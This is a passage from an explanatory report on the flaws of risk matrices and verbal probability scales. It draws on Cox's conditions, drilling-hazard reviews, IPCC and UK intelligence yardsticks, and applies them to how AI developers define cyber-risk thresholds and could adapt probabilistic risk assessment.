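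The matrix can also mislead a company about where to spend money. If safeguards halved the probability of Risk A to 0.45%, they would save an expected $225 million a year, but A would stay yellow. Cutting the probability of Risk B from 11% to 9.9% would save only $132,000 but would turn B from red to yellow. A manager whose target is to have fewer red cells would choose to work on B.

Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, defends the method from a security risk assessor's point of view. Talbot replies to critics that under ISO 31000, the international risk management standard, companies allocate resources in a later evaluation step and not by colour. This answers the criticism if the later step uses the underlying figures. However, Thomas and colleagues found that most companies have a policy of treating every red outcome as unacceptable, so in practice colour often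 determines the decision.

The colour also depends on how finely the analyst divides the scenarios. A 5% chance of losing $2 billion is red. If the analyst lists it as six separate routes to the same loss, each with a probability of about 0.83%, the matrix shows six yellow risks and no red one. The ISO guidance on matrices acknowledges that users cannot add risks up, so they cannot work out, for instance, how many low risks make a medium one. This matters for AI models because people can misuse them in many ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and often omit a method for judging the total.

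An analyst can remove the largest errors by making every band span a factor of ten, which makes the axes logarithmic. Probabilities of 0.1–1%, 1–10% and 10–100% score 1, 2 and 3. Damage of $10–100 million scores 1, and each further factor of ten adds a point. The analyst can then add the two scores, because adding exponents is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. Risk A scores 1 + 4 = 5 and Risk B scores 3 + 1 = 4, so A correctly ranks first.

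Smaller reversals are still possible. A 0.9% chance of losing $900 million scores 3, below Risk B, although its expected harm of $8.1 million is about six times Risk B's. But with tenfold bands a reversal cannot exceed a factor of ten, which is tolerable for AI risks whose sizes may differ by many powers of ten. The analyst also has to give every band an upper limit, so losses of $2 billion and $2 trillion can no longer share a cell.

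### Cox's conditions

Cox asked what a matrix would need in order to agree with a quantitative ranking, at least roughly. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post, explains the three conditions and most of the proof:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small increase in probability and severity cannot take a risk straight from green to red.
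- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size get the same colour. No grid can achieve this fully, because lines of equal risk are curves and cells are rectangles, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

The invented matrix breaks the first two conditions. The 0.9% chance of losing $900 million is green, although its expected harm is larger than that of Risk B, which is red. Near the corner where the limits of 1% and $1 billion meet, a 0.99% chance of losing $990 million is green and a 1.01% chance of losing $1.01 billion is red, although their expected harms are nearly equal, at $9.8 million and $10.2 million.

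Weak consistency alone rules out many colourings. Every cell in the row for the lowest probabilities contains some tiny risks, because a low enough probability makes the risk tiny however severe the event is. Some of these risks are smaller than risks in the green corner, so no cell in that row can be red. The same argument applies to the column for the lowest severities. A red cell also cannot share an edge with a green one. A curve of equal risk that crosses the shared edge slopes downwards, so part of the green cell lies above the curve, where risks are higher, and part of the red cell lies below it.

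With all three conditions, a three-by-three matrix in three colours can have only one pattern:

| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | green | yellow | red |
| Medium | green | yellow | yellow |
| Low | green | green | green |

This result holds for axes that run from 0 to 1 in equal steps. It does not fix the invented matrix, where the pattern would turn Risk A green even though its expected harm is larger than that of some red risks, such as an 11% chance of losing $1.1 billion. The cause is again that the top damage band has no upper limit. The pattern also alarms people who worry about catastrophes, because every severe but unlikely event is green. Cox's conditions make the colours agree with probability multiplied by severity as far as a grid allows, but they do not account for extra aversion to disaster.

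Even a matrix that meets the conditions can reliably rank only a small share of hazard pairs. The colours guarantee the right order only when one hazard is red and the other green. If hazards are spread evenly over the pattern above, which has one red cell and five green ones out of nine, this happens for 2 × 1/9 × 5/9 of pairs, or about 12%. Cox writes that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, for example less than 10%. A yellow rating doesn't guarantee the order of any pair, because yellow is there in Cox's scheme to keep red and green apart. Thomas and colleagues found that practitioners nevertheless read it as "medium risk".

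A matrix reliably ranks only the obvious pairs of risks, which is still useful. If the matrix meets the conditions, a team with one afternoon to assess fifty possible misuses of a model can set aside the green ones and spend its time on the rest. Talbot makes a similar case from experience, arguing that combining related entries usually shrinks a long list to a few dozen risks, and that a five-by-five matrix can handle about 20. Talbot also points out that Cox's paper, which many people read as a condemnation of matrices, concludes that they "should be used with caution" and with careful explanations of the judgements behind them. Krisper, by contrast, lists 24 problems with matrices and recommends avoiding them altogether.

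### Rare catastrophes and negative correlation

Cox's most serious charge is that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe hazards are rare and mild ones frequent, so that probability and severity are negatively correlated. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out the example. Both axes run from 0 to 1, and frequency and severity always add up to a constant, for which 0.75 is a convenient value. The matrix has two bands on each axis, split at 0.5. A hazard is low if both values are below 0.5 and medium if one of them is above. Two hazards then come out as follows:

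- severity 0.4 × frequency 0.35 = 0.14, low
- severity 0.6 × frequency 0.15 = 0.09, medium

With these numbers, every medium hazard has a risk below 0.125, and every low hazard has a risk of at least 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of a low and a medium hazard in the wrong order, whereas tossing a coin would rank half of them correctly.

Risks from AI may well have this pattern. Fraud with AI-written messages is common and does limited damage each time, while nobody has yet used a model to start a pandemic. Safety work probably strengthens the correlation. Vatanpour and colleagues observe that risk management in general has made the most serious hazards rarer, and AI developers concentrate their safeguards on the worst outcomes. If these safeguards make catastrophes less likely but no less severe, catastrophes end up in the corner of the matrix where frequency is lowest and severity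 highest.

Whether a negative correlation between probability and severity makes a matrix fail depends on how quickly probability falls as severity rises. In Cox's example, probability falls so fast that the most severe hazards carry little risk, and the matrix overrates them. For AI, probability could fall slowly enough that rare catastrophes account for most of the expected harm, and the invented matrix would then underrate them, as it does Risk A. To tell which error they are making, raters would need to estimate the probabilities, which the matrix let them avoid doing.

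Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian estimates of how common each was among donors or, for one disease, in the whole population. They assigned severity by judgement, on a scale from 10 to 100,000. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the matrix's colours still ranked the infections correctly by risk. However, the matrix gave the same green rating to infections whose risks differed by a factor of up to 1,000.

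The researchers had to add four artificial hazards, based on a curve fitted to the data, to produce a reversal. The matrix rated two of these medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, but rated a real virus with a risk of 3 low. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. The test is reassuring about using matrices for blood transfusion risks, but it covers only twelve hazards, and AI developers have no comparable record of frequencies to repeat it with.

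### How scoring changed the order of drilling hazards

To review how petroleum engineers use risk matrices, Thomas and colleagues searched OnePetro, a database of the industry's technical papers, and found 527 papers that mentioned them. They dropped 120 from before 2000 and, of the rest, kept the 68 that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. After removing papers that repeated the same example, they had 30. The sample includes only what advocates published, so it can't show how companies use matrices from day to day, but advocates presumably chose good examples.

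All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's conditions. In eight of them, a rare catastrophe in a yellow cell could have a higher expected loss than outcomes in red cells, the same fault that puts Risk B ahead of Risk A.

The review's main example comes from a paper on the hazards of losing fluid while drilling a well. Its matrix has six bands on each axis, scored from 1 to 6. Thomas and colleagues multiplied the scores, which is common practice, while the original paper treated cells on the same diagonal as equal, which amounts to adding them. Some companies also number the bands the other way round, so that 1 is the worst. The same three outcomes then rank as follows:

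| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Multiplied, 6 is worst | Added, 6 is worst | Multiplied, 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 9 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 8 (joint second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 8 (joint second) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

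When 1 is the worst score, the lowest product marks the greatest risk. Multiplying scores can rank the same risks differently under this numbering than when 1 is the best score. Switching between the two can move a blowout from last place to first, although nothing about the well has changed. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of the review in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, reports that five of the 30 papers made 1 the worst score. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, Bratvold asked when he presented the work whether such a technique would survive scrutiny in court.

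Neither numbering captures the size of a blowout, because the top band covers every loss above $20 million. The expected loss is $1 million for a $20 million blowout, about the same as for the other outcomes, but $2.5 billion for a $50 billion blowout, which is roughly what the 2010 Macondo blowout cost BP. The reviewers also found that small changes in the width of the bands could reorder the risks, although the order stayed stable when higher scores meant worse consequences.

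Talbot objects that "severe losses" and "blowout" are too vague for any tool to rate, because each can have many causes and consequences. Talbot adds that multiplying scores is a misuse that companies can easily stop. That is right, and a company that stops multiplying avoids the reversal in the table, but its matrix still has the problems with colours that Cox described. A more precise description of a blowout would help only if the matrix had separate bands for its possible costs.

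At least one AI developer multiplies scores in the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a framework that rates each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, a range consistent with scoring each factor from 1 to 4. On that scale, a likely, trivial hazard (4 × 1) gets the same score as an unlikely catastrophe (1 × 4) if both are equally easy to observe. But if the catastrophe is a million times as harmful and a hundredth as likely, its expected harm is 10,000 times as large. The framework also gives lower scores to hazards that are easy to detect. This makes sense if someone can act on the warning in time, but Krisper, discussing a similar method in engineering, doubts that detecting a hazard makes it less severe.

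Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, but conceded that using one may be better than doing nothing, since any method that gets people to discuss risks will help. Defenders of matrices give this discussion more weight. Julian Talbot (2018) wrote that it is sometimes more useful than the rating. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a study of how to spot harms before building an AI product, proposes matrices as a way for designers and data scientists to pool what they know and see which ideas are riskiest. The European Food Safety Authority writes in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* that a matrix makes an assessment more consistent and transparent. Like NIST, though, it wants each level clearly defined, preferably in numbers.

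None of these benefits requires anyone to act on the colour, and a team could have the same discussion using a list of probabilities and losses. Wall argues that a matrix needs the same information as such a list, because an expert who puts an event in the band from 1% to 10% has already estimated its probability, only less precisely. This is Wall's answer to the usual objection that the data for a list do not exist. Wall would rather experts helped build a model of the variables that determine the outcome.

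## How people read words such as likely, severe and meaningful

Wall argues that an expert who picks a band has already estimated a probability, but this holds only if the bands have numbers. If an axis has the label "unlikely", or a company's threshold refers to "meaningful" help, colleagues can agree on a rating while holding very different beliefs about the danger. Psychologists and intelligence agencies have measured how differently people read such words. Most of this research concerns words for probability, and less of it covers the words for size and degree that AI companies use.

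### Where judgement enters a rating

Two teams rating the same model's skill at cyberattacks may begin with different scenarios and so reach different ratings. Meta's framework covers automated scams in which the model spends a long time winning a victim's trust, while most other companies' cyber thresholds concern break-ins and software flaws. A model that was excellent at fraud but mediocre at hacking could therefore reach Meta's threshold and no other company's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that nine of twelve companies monitor two to four fields of risk, and that most do not explain why they left out the others.

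The teams then have to interpret the threshold and decide whether the tests show that the model has reached it. One team may trust a high score on capture-the-flag exercises, while the other gives more weight to a realistic exercise in which the model got stuck. Finally, each team picks a category, and it could place a model near the boundary on either side.

If the teams made the same choice 80% of the time at each of these four stages, and the stages were independent, they would agree at all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). They might still arrive at the same rating after making different choices, in which case the rating alone would not show that they had disagreed.

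### The meaning of "serious possibility"

Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which prepared intelligence forecasts for the US government. In March 1951 the board concluded that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, as Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a senior State Department official asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

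Kent and a colleague drew up a scale that gave each term a number. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. Some colleagues, whom Kent calls the "poets", resisted. One of them argued that artificial definitions give language a bogus precision. The poets also made the practical objection that many readers would miss the precise meaning however carefully the writer chose the term. Kent deplored this but accepted it was true, and gave up trying to get an agreed vocabulary.

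Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to find which terms people already understood in the same way. Respondents gave a percentage for each of 41 expressions or marked it as impossible to quantify. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common answer. "Probably" easily met this threshold, as 90% of analysts gave answers close to 75%. There was no consensus on "serious possibility", for which only 49% of analysts gave answers close to the most common one, 60%, and most answers ranged from 25% to 95%.

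Wark also asked about words for amounts, which matter more for AI thresholds. About a third of respondents declined to give a range for a "significant" or "substantial" portion, and the most common answer from the others was 20–50%. For "many", 40% declined, and the most common answer was 10 to 1,000. The survey was informal, and Wark suspected that people who disliked numerical definitions had not replied, so the real disagreement may have been wider.

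The meaning people give a word such as "likely" varies more from person to person than it does for one person over time. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews that found individuals fairly consistent in how they read a term, though some studies dispute this. If the reviews are right, one rater's successive ratings of a company's models can be comparable even when different raters' ratings of two companies are not.

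### Numbers beside the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, uses a scale much like Kent's. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports a test of whether readers follow this scale. In the test, 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them altered. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest that would fit.

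One group had no guidance, and another could open the panel's conversion table at any time. A third group saw the panel's numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

The conversion table helped only a little. For the four main terms, participants' ranges fell entirely within the panel's definitions 6% of the time without guidance and 13.5% of the time with the table. Printing numbers beside the words worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, still above the 10% limit printed beside the term. Half of the participants who saw the numbers still put at least two terms in the wrong order, compared with 64% of those who did not see them.

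*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Again, printing the ranges beside the words brought readings closer to the definitions, and it doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

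Part of the problem is that the panel's definitions do not match ordinary usage. Budescu and colleagues used American responses to work out boundaries closer to what people mean by the words, then checked them against responses from Britain and Australia. They report that about 40% of readings fitted the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the panel's, but most readings still fell outside the new ones.

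An AI company's staff would have more practice with the company's terms than these participants, who were members of the public. But Kent's board members also had practice, and they still disagreed about a sentence they had discussed. *Verbal probabilities* notes that readers interpret words for probability differently when the consequences are more severe or easier to remember, which may add to the disagreement about AI risks. The same reader may therefore take "unlikely" to mean one probability for a pandemic and another for a data leak.

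A clear probability also does not help if the event is vague. One sentence from the panel's report called a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current "very unlikely". Two people could agree that "very unlikely" means less than 10% and still disagree about what counts as large or abrupt. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define the event as precisely as possible before giving its probability. AI companies' thresholds usually include no probability, so most of their ambiguity is in how they describe the event.

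### How people read a risk matrix

Readers of a risk matrix have to interpret two scales at once. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments modelled on the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of threats such as floods and terrorist attacks. The register has five likelihood categories, each about five times as high as the one before, from under 0.2% to over 25%. Readers who see the labels 1 to 5 may assume the steps are equal, so moving a risk from level 3 to level 1 looks like a bigger reduction than moving one from level 5 to level 4. On the fivefold scale, with level 1 counted as 1, the drop from level 5 to level 4 (625 to 125) is about 20 times as large as the drop from level 3 to level 1 (25 to 1).

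In the first experiment, 1,426 people, representative of the UK population by age and sex, saw flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. People who saw the standard matrix answered an average of 6.8 out of 8 basic questions correctly, such as which of two risks was more likely. They scored only 7.6 out of 18 on harder questions, which asked them to compare the sizes of risks or reductions. People who read the text scored 7.2 on the harder questions, and only the logarithmic matrix group, with 7.75, did significantly better than the text group.

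The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Some people saw the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, though the researchers told both groups that each level was five times the last. The labels running up to 625 raised the average comparison score from 7.6 to 10.4 out of 18. Much of the gain remained after excluding questions that people could answer by reading a ratio off the axis. Scores on the basic questions dropped slightly, perhaps because the labels were unfamiliar. Moving the explanations from a separate key onto the axes made no significant difference overall.

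No design changed people's preferences. In both experiments, participants slightly preferred reducing a flood's impact to reducing its likelihood, although on a scale with fivefold steps for both impact and likelihood, either choice cuts the expected harm by the same proportion.

The experiments tested members of the public with only one or two risks at a time, and did not test the effect of colours. Professionals who use matrices regularly may do better with the format they know. Still, the simplest change, printing labels that reflect the true size of the steps, had by far the largest effect. AI companies cannot make this change to their own levels, because nobody has said how many times more dangerous Critical is than High.

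### Company thresholds for cyberattacks

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, collects the thresholds that companies had published for cyberattacks by January 2026. Several concern zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker has not yet fixed. In shortened form:

| Company and level | What the model can do | Words open to interpretation |
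|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against protected targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working zero-day attacks on protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | "many", "hardened", "novel" |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Enhance or automate destructive attacks | "significantly", "sophisticated" |
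| Google DeepMind, Level 1 | Give enough help with attacks to add expected harm | "sufficient uplift", "high-impact", "severe scale" |
| Amazon, Critical | Help someone with undergraduate-level knowledge find new flaws and automate attacks on them | "material uplift", "high-value" |
| Microsoft, High | Help people with low to medium skill carry out destructive attacks | "meaningful uplift", "highly disruptive" |
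| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and use flaws that would take expert teams a month or more | "significantly less" than black-market cost, "short amount of time" |
| Magic, Critical | Cut an expert's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold | "substantial chance", in a further condition |

Some of these texts have since changed. Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy in February 2026, and OpenAI plans to rewrite its framework.

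Two careful raters could read the same trial correctly and still disagree about whether it shows what Microsoft calls "meaningful uplift". In an invented example, unskilled attackers succeed 2% of the time without a model and 3% of the time with it. One rater would call this meaningful because the number of successful attacks would rise by half. The other would not, because 97% of attempts still fail. Microsoft's wording does not specify whether to measure the relative increase, the absolute increase or the damage that the extra attacks would do.

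"Hardened" in OpenAI's threshold has more than one reasonable reading. Meta gives full patching and a second proof of identity at login as examples of what makes a corporate network well protected. A rater who applied this standard to OpenAI's threshold could count a success against such a network in a laboratory. Another might also require a security team that watches for intruders and responds, since real companies often have one. The choice could decide whether a model is rated High.

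The word "severe" does not refer to a fixed amount of harm. For OpenAI, severe harm starts at thousands of casualties, while xAI defines a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the UK's terrorism threat levels, "severe" describes the likelihood of an attack rather than the amount of harm. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) defines it as "an attack is highly likely", and "critical" means that an attack is highly likely in the near future.

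Jackson and colleagues also point out that many thresholds do not specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, although the same model may be useless to one and valuable to the other. They add that thresholds tend to concentrate on dramatic new abilities, and so could miss gradual changes in ordinary attacks such as phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords. This second criticism is weaker now that OpenAI has designated Astra as Critical, since at least one of the dramatic abilities was closer than it seemed in January.

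Numbers would remove some of this ambiguity, and a few companies have used them. Raters can measure Magic's tenfold reduction in cost and Meta's month of expert work. OpenAI's first framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing key tasks in a cyber operation. The company later dropped this figure, and Jackson and colleagues found no stated reason.

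### When a threshold becomes inconvenient

Unlike the two raters who disagree about Microsoft's threshold, a company has a stake in the answer, because reaching a threshold can mean paying for safeguards or delaying a release. For example, its staff might expect any doubling of novices' success to count as "meaningful uplift". If a trial finds such a doubling when launch is a week away, the team could decide that the uplift is not meaningful because most novices still failed. They could do this without lying, and outsiders would see no change in the policy.

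A precise threshold doesn't remove a company's incentive to change it, but it makes the change easier to see. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the company's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and that the final framework, released in August, no longer contained them. This does not establish why xAI removed the thresholds, but outsiders could compare the draft, the test results and the final text. They could not have done so if the draft had used a word such as "significant" instead of specific thresholds.

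The same study found other revisions that weakened commitments or made them less specific, often without a published explanation. Some of these changes may have been sensible corrections. The researchers argue that companies should publish a log of changes with reasons so that readers can tell which changes are sensible.

A threshold can also loosen without anyone rewriting or reinterpreting it. Amazon measures uplift against other publicly available research and tools. If free models improve, the same Amazon model adds less to what an attacker could already do, so it may stay below the threshold while the total danger grows. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparisons with existing models can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. OpenAI avoids this by using a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. There is a reasonable case for a moving baseline, because withholding a model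 does little good if attackers can download an equivalent. But a company that uses one measures its own contribution, so someone else has to track the total danger.

### Definitions, more raters and outside review

Defenders of qualitative ratings can reply that judgement is unavoidable. Numerical estimates also require someone to choose the scenarios, and experts who give numbers also disagree. On this view, the aim should be to reduce disagreement by using written definitions, several raters and outside review.

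Written definitions help when they refer to something observable. "Fully patched" is easier to check than "hardened", and Amazon's example of undergraduate-level knowledge is better than "moderately skilled" alone. A definition that replaces one adjective with another helps little. The experiments on the climate panel's scale suggest that people keep using their own meanings unless they can see the definition as they read, so a company should print it on the form where raters enter their judgement.

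Using several raters can reveal disagreements that a single rater would miss. The SaferAI study of company frameworks, itself a qualitative rating, used this kind of check. One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance. Two more then reviewed every score, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. Readers who disagree with a score can use the published reasons to find exactly where they disagree.

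Agreement after discussion is weak evidence that people mean the same thing. Kent's board discussed its sentence until everyone accepted it, yet its members understood it differently. A better test is for raters, before they talk, to separately write down their ratings and what they took the key words to mean. A company could then publish how often the first ratings matched.

Adding raters from the same company would do little about incentives, because they all work for an employer that wants to release the model. Countering those incentives requires independent reviewers with access to the tests as well as the final report. These reviewers can still honestly disagree about what "meaningful" means, so the company also needs clear definitions.

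### The UK's probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts use a compromise between words and numbers. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a "probability yardstick" of seven terms:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
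| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts choose one of these terms for each judgement and separately rate their confidence in the evidence behind it as high, moderate or low. They can therefore call an event "likely" with low confidence if they think it will probably happen but have poor sources. The government prefers words because most intelligence does not rest on quantitative data and a figure such as 55% might look too precise. It chose the terms and ranges to match the average reader's understanding, as Budescu recommends for the climate panel.

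The guidance is too optimistic in claiming that the yardstick "ensures that readers understand a judgement as the analyst intends". In the American experiment, a conversion table that readers could consult produced only a small improvement, and EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* draws the same conclusion from it. Officials who read intelligence reports every week may learn the scale, but occasional readers would probably do better with the range printed after each term.

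Official scales can also confuse readers who meet several of them, because they define the same word differently. "Likely" means 55–75% on the British government's yardstick. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives ranges of 60–90% for NATO, 66–90% for EFSA and 66–100% for the IPCC. An 80% probability is therefore "likely" on NATO's scale but "highly likely" on the British one.

Officials already apply the yardstick to AI. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the UK on cyber threats, used it throughout *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. The NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions, and a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the National Risk Register also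 uses the yardstick to score the likelihood of deliberate attacks over the next two years.

The NCSC also judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks "unlikely" to 2027, which means a probability of roughly 25–35% on the yardstick. Jackson and colleagues describe a November 2025 report by Anthropic that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. How close this comes to the predicted event depends on how strictly one reads "fully automated", which the yardstick does not define. Even an undisputed case would not prove the NCSC wrong, since events with a 30% probability happen three times in ten.

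The NCSC has since published projections to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, and it still uses terms from the yardstick. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026) calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. But when the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, launched its annual report in November, he used a phrase that is not one of the yardstick's seven terms. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes his warning of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". A listener might take "real prospect" to mean "realistic possibility", which is just below an even chance, or something much stronger.

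The scale's main weakness for rating the worst AI risks is its lowest category, "remote chance", which covers everything from just above zero to 5%. A one-in-20 chance of a pandemic would get the same term as a one-in-a-million chance. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power set their limits far below 5%, so they would need either numbers or many more categories at that end of the scale.

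## Scores and bands between words and numbers

The British yardstick puts every probability up to 5% into one category, but a scale can distinguish between these small probabilities without many more categories. If each band covers a factor of ten, seven bands cover the range from one in ten million to certainty. An assessor who could not defend a figure of 0.4% may still be able to defend a band of 0.1% to 1%.

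Many scoring schemes look like bands but award points, say from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for severity, that do not stand for any amount of probability or harm. Bands and points both count as semi-quantitative ratings, and an assessor may tick a "3" on a form in either case, but the difference matters when someone uses that number in arithmetic.

### Arithmetic with bands

Take an event with a yearly probability of 0.1% to 1% that would cause $1 billion to $10 billion of damage. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives the limits of the expected harm:

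- lowest: 0.1% × $1 billion = $1 million a year
- highest: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million a year

The assessor knows each input to within a factor of ten, but the product only to within a factor of 100. The extremes are unlikely, because both inputs would have to lie at the same end of their bands. If the inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, the expected harm has a 90% chance of being between about $2 million and $48 million.

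All this assumes that the assessor chose the right bands. If each choice could be off by one band in either direction, the range runs from $10,000 to $10 billion.

An assessor can number these bands and add the numbers, as on the logarithmic risk matrix. For example, scores of 1 to 5 could stand for probabilities from 0.001–0.01% up to 10–100%, and for damage from $1–10 million up to $10–100 billion. The event above then scores 3 for probability and 4 for damage, a total of 7. Every event with that total has an expected harm between $1 million and $100 million, while a total of 8 means $10 million to $1 billion. Because the ranges for neighbouring totals overlap, the higher total is certain to belong to the larger risk only when the totals differ by at least two.

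Multiplying the same scores goes wrong, even though the bands stand for real quantities:

| Probability (score) | Damage (score) | Expected harm per year | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01% (1) | $10–100 billion (5) | $100,000–$10 million | 6 | 5 |
| 0.1–1% (3) | $100 million–$1 billion (3) | $100,000–$10 million | 6 | 9 |
| 0.01–0.1% (2) | $100 million–$1 billion (3) | $10,000–$1 million | 5 | 6 |

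The first two events have the same range of expected harm, but multiplying the scores rates the second almost twice as high. It also rates the third event above the first, although the third event's range is ten times lower. The scores work like exponents, so multiplying them does not multiply the quantities they represent. Multiplying the scores especially understates the risk of rare catastrophes, because for any given sum of the two scores, the product is smallest when one is very low and the other very high.

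Multiplying the scores would be valid if they were proportional to real amounts, for example if each point stood for 10 percentage points of probability or $1 million of damage. The largest possible risk would then be only 25 times the smallest, whereas on the tenfold bands it is 100 million times the smallest. A typical form with scores from 1 to 5 doesn't specify either spacing, so neither adding nor multiplying the scores has a definite meaning.

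Even with tenfold bands, adding scores works only for combining the probability and damage of one event. It can't produce a total or an average for several events. Suppose one risk has an expected harm of $1 million a year and another $1 billion. Averaging their positions on a logarithmic scale gives about $32 million, but the true average is about $500 million. An assessor who wants a total has to convert the bands back into dollars.

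Tenfold bands are also too coarse at the top, where the 10–100% band includes both unlikely events and near certainties. Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, separate these cases. Odds from 1:1 to 10:1 cover probabilities of 50–91%, and odds from 10:1 to 100:1 cover 91–99%. Below about 10%, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so adding band numbers still works. Above that, the assessor should convert the odds to a probability before multiplying by the harm.

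### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers break a system such as a nuclear plant or spacecraft into parts, work out how the parts are connected and combine their failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, 2025) adapts the method to general-purpose AI and provides a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators to fill in.

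The engineers' method doesn't transfer directly. A power grid consists of generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into such parts. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers did not foresee. Because there is so little history to draw on, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place both likelihood and severity in bands about one order of magnitude wide, rather than give exact probabilities.

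Assessors first look for hazards by working through the system's "aspects", which include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as use the internet). They also consider the areas of society it could affect. This makes them look beyond widely discussed dangers, which partly answers the complaint by Collman and colleagues that companies guard only against the scenarios they have listed. The resulting list can't be complete, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer in the estimate for dangers that nobody has foreseen. This buffer serves much the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's category "other".

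For each hazard, assessors then trace a pathway between the system and harm in society, reasoning both forwards and backwards. In a hypothetical example, they might reason forwards from a model that is good at finding software flaws. Criminals could use it to break into a company that supplies many hospitals, the hospitals could lose their records, and patients could die because treatment is delayed. Reasoning backwards from delayed treatment, assessors might find a route they had missed, such as a hospital relying on the model to schedule operations.

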